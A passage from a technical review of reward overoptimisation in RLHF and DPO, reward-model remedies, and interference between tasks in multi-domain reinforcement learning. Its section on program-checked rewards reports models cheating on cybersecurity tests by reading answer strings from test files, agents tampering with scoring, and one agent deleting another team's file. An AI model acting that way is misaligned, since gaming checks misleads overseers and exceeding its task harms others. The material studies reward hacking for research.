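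Optimising any imperfect proxy reward carries some risk of lowering real quality. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a theorem by Skalse et al. showing that, if every possible policy is allowed, optimising one reward is certain not to lower another only in trivial cases, such as when one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. The theorem does not show whether training will find a harmful policy, or how soon, so developers still need to measure whether and when quality falls.

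### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

A policy trained with DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its quality can still rise and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which learn from the same kind of comparisons but with different loss functions. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

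With loose KL limits, most models performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, so stopping after one pass, the usual guard against reward overfitting, would have been too late. IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation. Correcting for length did not eliminate it and may have made it worse.

The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters. But in DPO the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger network probably also means a better reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* lists a third result, by Pan et al., in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards more and earned less true reward. The effect of model size on overoptimisation therefore seems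 to depend on which part of the system grows.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself. However, a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fits about as well, so the experiment does not favour either formula.

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the problem arises because very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference policy gives the first two equal probability. Labellers compare those two twice, preferring a different one each time, and never compare the third. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two answers' probabilities, and it is lowest when they remain equally likely. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them a probability of one half, or by giving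 each one millionth and the third answer almost all the probability. In a small artificial environment with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

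Their model assumes a huge pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer in the pool is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$. This makes $p$ a measure of the overlap between prompts, because it determines how many of the answers already compared are also candidates for a new prompt. The gain over the reference policy is then at most

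$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The two terms come from separate limits. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the new prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the case where no suitable answer has been compared.

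The KL budget sets the other limit on the gain. For any positive $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy for which a policy comes within a constant factor of the combined bound, under mild conditions on the amount of data.

The table shows the upper bound for 300,000 comparisons when the KL budget is large enough not to matter. It also shows the KL budget at which the data become the tighter limit.

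| Overlap $p$ | Relevant answers, $2pM$ | Largest gain, in standard deviations | KL budget the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 4.2 | 8.7 nats |
| 0.0001 | 60 | 2.9 | 4.1 nats |
| 0.000001 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 nats |

Reducing the overlap a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, lowers the bound by less than a third but roughly halves the useful KL budget, from 8.7 to 4.1 nats. In best-of-$n$ sampling, this is a drop from about 16,000 draws to 165. Optimising beyond the useful budget exposes the policy to more of the proxy's errors without raising the bound. With an overlap of 0.01, collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise the bound only from 4.2 to 4.7 standard deviations.

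The bound never decreases as $K$ grows, so it limits how high the peak can be but does not predict the fall afterwards. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested it on peaks. They used a reward model of 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

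For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gains, compared with 80 per cent for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57 per cent for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the predicted curve. With the larger proxies and error-free labels, the test did favour $\sqrt{\log M}$. The slow growth is therefore well established for this setting, but its exact form is less certain. The predicted curve also fits better than its assumptions might suggest, since the gold rewards of individual prompts were often clearly skewed.

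### Early stopping, ensembles and pessimistic rewards

Stopping training when real quality peaks would prevent the decline, but the proxy reward cannot be used to identify the peak because it keeps rising afterwards. To find the peak, a developer has to obtain fresh judgements of the policy's current answers. Most other remedies try to make the policy rely less on scores that are likely to be wrong.

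Ensemble methods train several reward models and lower the reward where the models disagree. Other methods use a single reward model but assume that its scores are too high where it is uncertain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies, including its own method, SignCert-PO. The table shows the percentage of each policy's answers that a gold model scored above a human-written reference, for summarising Reddit posts and for following general instructions.

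| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No special remedy | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Regularised reward model (BSPO) | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| Pessimistic reward (AdvPO) | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
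| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On general instructions, reinforcement learning without a special remedy made both models worse. The ensemble undid most or all of that damage, but on summaries it did worse than no remedy, both in the two settings shown and in two others with larger models. Ono and colleagues gave the ensemble smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, which may have handicapped it, but larger ones did not help with Pythia 1B. Eisenstein et al. identified a basic weakness of ensembles, which is that if all the members have learned the same false pattern, their scores agree and the penalty disappears.

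SignCert-PO targets the errors that do most damage in GRPO-style training, which are those that put an answer on the wrong side of its group's average. For each answer, the method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move it to the other side:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

$A_j$ is the answer's reward minus the group's average, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The method multiplies $A_j$ by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. If it would take an error of $2\epsilon$ to change the sign of $A_j$, the answer counts half as much as before. If an error smaller than $\epsilon$ would change the sign, the answer gets a negative weight and the update goes in the opposite direction.

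In the test with Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached its highest gold reward at about 100 nats. Even perfect early stopping would have given a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO had at the end of training. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50 per cent, which is chance level. With SignCert-PO, it stayed around 60 per cent. This directly supports the explanation that the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers.

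SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method. Its advantage was also largest when preference data were scarce. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which real developers can't do without paying for many human judgements. In practice, then, the remedies would probably work less well, and a different one might come out best.

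Another approach is to build a reward model that is harder to exploit. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, make each score the sum of a few non-negative factors, with a probability distribution over their values and weights. Training pushes the weights of unreliable factors towards zero. In best-of-$n$ tests, gold reward fell as the KL divergence grew with an ordinary reward model, but not with theirs. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training with the new reward model. On average, they preferred the trained model's answer in 51 per cent of pairs and the original's in 31 per cent. The sample is small, but using human judges avoids the circularity of testing one reward model with another.

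### Updating the reward model during training

If a proxy fails because the policy's answers have changed, developers can collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that $k$ rounds of training each cover a distance of $d/k$, with a new reward model for every round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

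$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$. It does not improve the part that depends on $a$, so random error in the proxy remains. The benefit also shrinks with each round, from $0.69\,bd$ for the second to $0.11\,bd$ for the tenth. Wang and colleagues likewise report that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time. The formula fails at short distances, so it can't hold for very many rounds.

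Collecting new comparisons and fully retraining the reward model are expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates only a small part of the reward model after each training step and needs no new labels. R2M also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. For each prompt, it trains on a pair of answers, with the highest-reward answer as the winner and the lowest-reward answer as the loser.

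Huang and colleagues tested R2M with a standard reinforcement learning method. R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent, and the win rate of a smaller model on Reddit summaries from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. The AlpacaEval gain depended on the activations, since replacing them with random noise lowered the result to 25.4 per cent, below that of ordinary training. Updating the reward model's final layer without the activations helped on AlpacaEval but lowered the win rate on summaries to 66.9 per cent.

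A reward model that learns from its own rankings receives no new information about what people want. If it consistently ranks a flattering answer above an honest one, R2M will train it to do so more confidently. Huang and colleagues also report results at the end of training and do not track the gold reward as the policy changes. R2M produced better policies in these tests, but the results do not show how much further a policy could change before its quality fell.

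### Gaming a program that checks the answer

If a program checks the answers in place of a reward model, the result is still a proxy for quality, because a model can sometimes pass the tests without doing the task.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compared how often 22 leading models passed 23 cybersecurity tasks with how often they solved them honestly. To pass, a model had to submit a secret string that it was supposed to obtain by breaking into a practice system. Some models instead searched the internet for published solutions or read the string from the test software's files. On average, models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. Models cheated in 37 per cent of all passes, and only one model never cheated. The check accurately confirmed that the submitted strings were correct, but it could not detect how the models had obtained them.

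With the strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, the models' cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions.

More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan tests this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which has results for 20 models across 25 scenarios. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring program or reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of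 runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, according to Gray Swan.

These rates describe how finished models behave in tests, not how cheating changes as training continues, so they do not provide a curve like those for learned reward models. They do show that a gap between proxy and gold reward remains when a program replaces the reward model, and that it can be very small for one model and very large for another. Ensembles of reward models do not help here, so developers have to write better checks or inspect how the model reached its answer.

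### What the experiments show about other tasks

None of the experiments behind the scaling laws tested a policy on a kind of task absent from its training. Gao and colleagues optimised and evaluated policies on the same broad range of instructions. In their main experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection of Reddit summaries. Aouad and colleagues tested on new prompts, but the mix of topics was nearly the same, with coding making up 33 per cent of the training prompts and 34 per cent of the test prompts. This work strongly supports the claim that too much optimisation makes a policy worse at what it was trained to do. A specialist model with its own imperfect reward model would face the same danger.

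Under the assumption that the rewards of different answers are independent, the possible gain approaches zero as the overlap $p$ does, which would make comparisons from everyday chat useless for questions about drug interactions. In a real network, however, a reward model may learn from chat to score accurate answers above inaccurate ones and do the same for medical questions, so $p$ may not capture everything two tasks have in common. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylised quantity and do not estimate it for any pair of tasks.

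Duan and colleagues tested optimised policies on clearly different tasks. They trained two Llama models on 20,000 general instructions, then gave them eight standard tests, including school maths, programming, reading comprehension and trivia. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the individual test scores. For the models before training, the paper reports averages of 62.8 and 55.7, which are lower than the individual scores give and make the improvements look larger.

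| Reward model used in training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| Skywork baseline | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| Bayesian | 75.0 | 62.3 |

Training on the ordinary Skywork reward model did not lower either policy's average score, but it changed individual scores considerably. The first policy's reading comprehension score fell from 66.5 to 53.9 per cent, while its trivia score rose from 32.6 to 49.0 per cent. With the Bayesian reward model, nearly all of the first policy's improvement came from these two tests. Its trivia score rose to 72.0 per cent, more than double the original. General instructions are unlikely to have taught it so many new facts, so it may mostly have learned to give answers in the form the test requires. The second policy's score on a common-sense sentence completion test fell from 72.5 to 60.7 per cent with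 the Bayesian reward model, but rose slightly with the ordinary one.

Optimising for general instructions can greatly improve or worsen performance on other tasks. But Duan and colleagues tested each policy only after a single pass of training, so their results cannot show whether too much optimisation caused the declines. Testing that would require measuring performance on the untrained tasks repeatedly as the policy moved away from its starting point.

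## What training on some tasks does to performance on others

A policy that has overfitted to its training tasks should improve on those tasks but stay the same or get worse on others. Some researchers check for this by training a policy on one kind of task and testing it on the rest. Others train one policy on several kinds of task and compare it with specialists, models each trained with reinforcement learning on a single domain. Both groups are looking for interference, a loss of performance on one task caused by training on another.

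### Training on a narrow set of tasks

Kirk et al. (2023) found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In one test, models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles instead. RLHF's lead grew as the test inputs became less like the training inputs, so these early results did not suggest that reinforcement learning ties a model to its training tasks. RLHF also made the answers less varied.

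Chu et al. (2025) found a sharper contrast in a card game where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved the model's play under the new rule, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse.

Reinforcement learning on one domain can improve performance on another. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that first went through supervised training. Reinforcement learning on maths alone then raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.68 to 58.46 per cent, while reinforcement learning on science questions raised it only to 53.79 per cent. The researchers say this is because these questions depend more on reasoning and calculation than on knowing science.

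In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained four specialists from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model its developer had already trained well beyond next-token prediction. A program checked the answers in maths, code and general question answering, and a language model judged the creative writing. The table shows how each specialist scored in all four domains.

| Training | Maths | Code | Question answering | Writing |
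|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| Maths only | 66.8 | 34.7 | 60.8 | 81.4 |
| Code only | 59.6 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 82.4 |
| Question answering only | 55.3 | 32.1 | 63.3 | 81.8 |
| Writing only | 39.8 | 28.2 | 60.5 | 86.2 |

Training on code raised the maths score by 16 points, and training on question answering raised it by 12. The largest loss on an untrained domain was 3.4 points, in maths after training on writing. Part of the gain in maths may come from learning to finish answers in time rather than from better maths. Training cut answers off at about 16,000 tokens, and any domain that needs long reasoning could teach a model to finish within that limit.

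Training on one task can fail to generalise to another without harming performance on it. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on tool use raised the score on a test of calling software tools from 50 to 59 per cent, but training on maths, code, science or instruction following left the score within a point of where it started. The answers in those four domains contain no tool calls, so they give a model no practice at making them.

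### A model built to fail

Researchers can build a model in which training on some tasks destroys performance on others. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. They took easy multiple-choice science questions and put one of six labels, A to F, in front of each. They scripted 20 policies, one for every way of choosing three labels out of six. Each policy answers correctly under its own three labels and refuses under the other three.

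Supervised training on this script produced a model that behaved as if it picked one of the 20 policies for each answer, and said which. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, D and F. Accuracy under those labels rose to about 60 per cent and accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero, because the model had learned to follow the policy named ADF every time. It can't have forgotten how to answer the questions, since they were the same under every label.

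A short calculation explains the collapse. Suppose the model follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and training changes only the numbers $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on the training questions, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j.$$

A policy gains probability when its reward is above the current average. ADF gets the full reward. The nine policies that share two labels with it get two thirds as much, the nine that share one label get one third, and BCE gets nothing. ADF's reward therefore stays above the average until ADF has all the probability.

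The script omits a policy that could change the outcome, one that answers under all six labels. This policy would earn exactly as much as ADF in training, so the reward would not favour either. By the same equation, whichever started with the higher probability would pull ahead. An ordinary model has probably learned a general habit of answering questions far more firmly than a habit of answering only under certain labels. If so, training would strengthen the general habit, which would fit the positive transfer between reasoning domains. However, nobody has measured these starting probabilities in a real model.

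Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as artificial and do not expect natural failures to look much like it. The construction proves that a model can do well on its training tasks and still collapse on others, but it doesn't show how likely such a collapse is.

### How two tasks can pull the weights in different directions

When one policy trains on several tasks, each update can affect its performance on all of them. A task's gradient, $g$, points in the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that task's reward fastest. A small step $v$ changes the reward by about $g \cdot v$. Two tasks' gradients conflict when $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, because a small step along either gradient then lowers the other task's reward.

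Suppose an invented network has only two weights, with a maths gradient of $(4, 0)$ and a chat gradient of $(-2, 1)$. The gradients conflict because their dot product is negative (−8). Ordinary training adds them and moves along $(2, 1)$. The maths gradient is longer, so it dominates the sum, and for each unit of step size the maths reward rises by 8 while the chat reward falls by 3.

Yu et al. proposed a remedy in 2020, which they called gradient surgery. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

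$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2,$$

and likewise for $g_2$. In the example, the maths gradient becomes $(0.8, 1.6)$ and the chat gradient becomes $(0, 1)$.

| Update | Direction | Change in maths reward | Change in chat reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | +8 | −3 |
| Sum after surgery | (0.8, 2.6) | +3.2 | +1 |

With two conflicting tasks, each reward changes by $\lVert g_i \rVert^2 (1 - \cos^2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the original gradients. This is never negative, so neither reward falls, but maths now improves less than half as fast. The guarantee holds only when steps are small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate, and it fails for three or more tasks, because removing a conflict with one task can bring back a conflict with another.

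Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, apply the projection separately to each module of the network, such as the attention weights of one layer. The ordinary method uses only the total across modules, so it can miss differences between them. If two tasks agree in one module, with a product of +5, and conflict in another, with −4, the total is +1 and the ordinary method leaves the gradients unchanged in both. If the products are +4 and −5, the total is −1 and it changes the gradients in both modules, including the one where the tasks agree.

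### Interference between maths and chat

Cai and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-7B and did no supervised training of their own. A program checked the final answers in maths, and the chat reward came from the same Skywork reward model that doubled answer length in Li and colleagues' experiments. They trained the policy on the domains separately, in sequence, or mixed in every batch, always with two passes through each domain's data. The scores are averages over three maths tests and three chat tests.

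| Training | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mixed, with modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |
| Mixed, with instruction following added | 59.3 | 49.3 |

A model trained on maths and then chat scored 9.6 points lower in chat than one trained only on chat. Reversing the order left the model 0.9 points lower in maths than one trained only on maths. (The paper's text gives this second gap as 1.3, which is the maths deficit when maths comes first.) A model trained on a mixture of the two scored 2.4 points below the maths-only model in maths and 9.9 below the chat-only model in chat. Even a mixture with 90 per cent maths fell short of the maths-only model in maths.

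The researchers attribute the effect of order to entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Maths training usually lowers entropy, and chat training raises it. A policy with lower entropy after maths training produces fewer kinds of chat answer, which leaves fewer for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Consistent with this, entropy on the chat data was lower when maths came first. The researchers did not test whether raising entropy by other means would remove the deficit.

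The opposite happened with Llama-3.1-8B, so the best training order depends on the model. Training it on chat after maths gave a chat score of 31.0, slightly above the 29.2 from chat training alone, while training it on maths after chat lowered the chat score to −0.1. The score can be negative because one of the chat tests gives negative marks to answers worse than a reference.

Even for Qwen, the whole of the average chat deficit comes from one test, AlpacaEval, on which mixed training scored 26.2 against 57.2 for chat training alone. Mixed training did better on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests (47.1 against 44.7), and a little worse on creative writing (40.7 against 41.7). AlpacaEval's score here is a win rate adjusted for answer length, so a change of style may have contributed to the gap, but this is a guess.

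Adding a third domain to the mixture, instruction following with program-checked rules, raised the chat score to 49.3, above the chat specialist's. This recovery suggests that maths and chat gradients do not inevitably conflict. Modular surgery had a large effect on the two-domain mixture but no clear effect on the three-domain mixture, where it raised the overall average from 44.6 to 45.0.

Sequential training could also almost eliminate a model's score on an earlier task. Qwen scored 0.9 on maths after training on maths, then chat, then instruction following, but 59.9 when chat came before maths. It is unlikely to have lost all its mathematical ability in one stage, and may instead have stopped giving its answers in a form the test could score.

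### Little interference among five domains

*To Mix or To Merge* reports a much milder result for maths, code, science, instruction following and tool use. After supervised training on 14 million examples covering reasoning, code, chat and tool use, the researchers trained a specialist in each domain for 400 steps and a single policy on a mixture of all five for 1,000 steps. A program supplied every reward.

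The mixed policy averaged 61.18 on nine tests, while the specialists, each tested only on its own domain, averaged 60.18. The mixed policy did better than the matching specialist on six tests and worse on three, two of which were the coding tests. It was trained on about 200 steps' worth of data from each domain, half of what a specialist had.

Mixed training matters to developers because it takes less computing time than the main alternative, which is to train specialists and then merge them into one model. The merged model scored 61.57, almost the same as the mixed one, but mixed training needed only 58.3 per cent of the graphics processor (GPU) hours used to train and merge the five specialists.

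The average hides losses on individual problems. Each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 was attempted 64 times. The individual scores show the mixed policy doing better than the maths specialist on 12 problems and worse on 9, although the paper reports 16 and 11. The mixed policy's success rate was 55 per cent against the specialist's 5 per cent on one problem, and 58 per cent against 81 per cent on another.

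A larger loss appeared in an untrained skill. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning and asked whether that reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The model's judgements scored 83.3 on average after the supervised stage, 77.0 to 91.1 for the specialists, and 58.1 for the mixed policy. This looks much like overfitting to the training tasks, because performance rose on all five of them but fell outside them.

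Still, the test has weaknesses. Each model judged its own answers, so the models were not tested on the same material. A response without a verdict in the required format counted as "insufficient", so a policy that had become less reliable at following the format would score lower for that alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ in their rewards, prior training and the baseline they emphasise. Later work lets us check each difference. The table compares mixed training with specialists in three studies. Each study uses its own tests, so only the gaps between the last two columns can be compared across studies, and only roughly.

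| Study | Domain | Source of reward | Specialist | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Maths | Program | 61.3 | 58.9 |
| | Chat | Reward model | 47.9 | 38.0 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Maths | Program | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| | Code | Program | 61.9 | 59.9 |
| | Science | Program | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| | Instruction following | Program | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| | Tool use | Program | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | Maths | Program | 66.8 | 64.8 |
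| | Code | Program | 52.7 | 48.6 |
| | Question answering | Program | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| | Writing | Language-model judge | 86.2 | 87.0 |

Learned rewards could explain the interference between tasks, but the evidence is mixed. The worst loss in the table is in chat, where a reward model gave the scores, and the study that used program-checked rewards for every task found little interference. In Ding and colleagues' results, however, writing, the only domain scored by a judge, gained slightly from mixed training, and code lost the most.

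Their sequential experiments are even harder to reconcile with this explanation. When they trained on question answering after code and maths, the maths score dropped from 66.5 to 59.9, even though a program checked every answer. When they trained on judge-scored writing straight after maths, the maths score was 67.2, compared with 66.8 for the maths specialist. So interference can occur without a learned reward, and training on judged answers does not always cause it. The Skywork reward model may still have some peculiarity that causes interference.

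Program-checked rewards can also conflict within a single task. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a maths answer one point for being correct, one for following a format and one for staying within a length limit. A wrong answer that met the format and length rules therefore earned more than a correct answer that broke both. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26 to 9 per cent.

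Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on the sum of three rewards, and by the end its average accuracy on three maths tests fell from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent. This resembles the overoptimisation of a flawed reward model, except that each reward was accurate and the problem came from adding them together. A version that gave more weight to whichever reward was lagging reached 60.7 per cent but scored lower on format and length.

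### The model's starting point

Heavy supervised training might protect a model from interference between domains by teaching it to tell them apart before reinforcement learning begins. *To Mix or To Merge* acknowledges that its supervised stage may have affected how much the domains helped one another. That stage was hard to leave out because the base model could hardly write working code or valid tool calls, so it would have earned almost no reward to learn from.

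But earlier training does not reliably protect a model. Ding and colleagues also began with a heavily trained model, and their mixed policy scored 4 points below the specialist on code. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a mixture of maths, code, instruction following and chat. Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no such earlier training, improved in all four. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did have earlier training, improved in maths and chat, barely changed in instruction following, and fell from 33.1 to 26.0 per cent in code.

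Training may lower a strong model's performance simply because the model starts from a higher level. Training on question answering raised the maths score of Ding and colleagues' original model from 43 to 55, but lowered it from 66 to 60 once the model had been trained on maths. The same rewards that lowered the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' Qwen model raised that of a much weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent. In each case, training seems to have moved the model towards a middling level, which was above the weaker model's starting score and below the stronger one's.

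This is a conjecture, and it doesn't by itself explain why the two February studies disagree. The supervised model in *To Mix or To Merge* was strong and still improved on every test. It may matter whether the earlier training covered the same domains as the later mixture, as it did in that study. Testing this would require repeating the mixture of maths and chat with the same Skywork reward model, once with that supervised stage and once without.

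A single policy could avoid the loss in code. Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a method that gives one domain extra weight at each step. Within that domain, the method discourages an update from raising the probability of tokens that the previous update lowered. On the same mixture, the code score rose to 45.3 per cent, while instruction following fell slightly, from 21.0 to 19.3.

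### The choice of baseline

How much interference a study finds depends on what it compares the mixed policy with. Mixed training nearly always compares well with the model before reinforcement learning, but sometimes compares poorly with specialists trained on a single domain. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their four domains separately and together, the separate runs did clearly better in maths, chat and instruction following, and slightly better in code.

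*To Mix or To Merge* mainly compares its mixed policy with merged specialists, which are themselves a compromise between domains and so an easier baseline than the one Cai and colleagues used. But the mixed policy also performed about as well as unmerged specialists, so the choice of baseline can't explain why one study found a 10-point deficit and the other an average gain of one point.

The measured loss also depends on how long the specialist used for comparison was trained. Cai and colleagues' chat specialist scored 47.9 after two passes through the chat data and 50.7 after four. A policy trained for four passes on chat and then two on maths scored 47.2 in chat and 61.6 in maths. Its maths score was slightly higher than the two-pass maths specialist's. In chat, it scored 0.7 points lower than the two-pass specialist and 3.5 points lower than the four-pass one.

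Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by training every policy until it stopped improving and keeping the checkpoint that did best on validation questions. Their mixed policy peaked after 1,035 steps, while the four specialists took 1,950 in total. The mixed policy scored one to four points lower than the specialists in three domains. This is probably the fairest single estimate of interference in a mixture, although each policy was trained only once.

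### Whether conflicting gradients predict the damage

If conflicting gradients caused interference, the damage should be worst where they conflict most. Lin and colleagues tested this in 32 small trials with Qwen3-4B, each with one update on maths and one on chat, by measuring how much less probable a fixed set of maths answers became. The rank correlation between gradient conflict and damage was not distinguishable from zero, whether they measured conflict across the whole set of weights they examined (−0.19) or module by module (−0.22).

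Another measure, backtracking, correlated better with the damage. It is the amount by which the chat update raised token probabilities that the maths update had lowered. The correlation was 0.40, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.69. This is suggestive, but the trials consisted of two tiny updates and measured damage as a change in probability, not in the number of problems solved.

Gradient surgery has been equally inconsistent. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the modular version raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score from 43.0 to 45.6 but lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's from 35.1 to 32.7. The smaller model's code score fell from 21.2 to 8.8 per cent. A small KL penalty worked better than surgery for that model, giving an average of 37.0.

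Ding and colleagues offer a reason why gradients can miss the problem. Write $L$ for the maths loss, which falls as performance improves, and $\delta$ for the change that later training makes to the weights. Then

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the maths loss and $H$ describes its curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes in each direction. Once maths training has converged, $g$ is close to zero. The first term is then small whatever the later task does, and the damage comes from the second.

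For instance, let the loss be $50x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, with training finished at the minimum. Moving $x$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving $y$ by 0.1 raises it by 0.005. The gradient at the minimum is zero along both axes, so it can't be used to tell the harmful move from the harmless one.

The direct evidence for this account is mixed. At the end of maths training, curvature along a direction of change that the researchers had identified as harmful was 4.5 to 7.4 times the curvature along random directions. But at two of the four checkpoints they examined, curvature along that direction was negative, and only positive curvature adds to the loss.

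Ding and colleagues also ran a test that didn't rely on a theory about curvature. They took the model that had become worse at maths after training on question answering, and undid that later training in selected units of the network. They chose units where it had made large changes that opposed those made by maths training. Restoring 9.8 per cent of the units recovered 57 per cent of the lost maths accuracy and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. When they restored 1.3 per cent, the selected units recovered 20 per cent of the loss, while the same number of random units recovered nothing. They did not test random units at 9.8 per cent.

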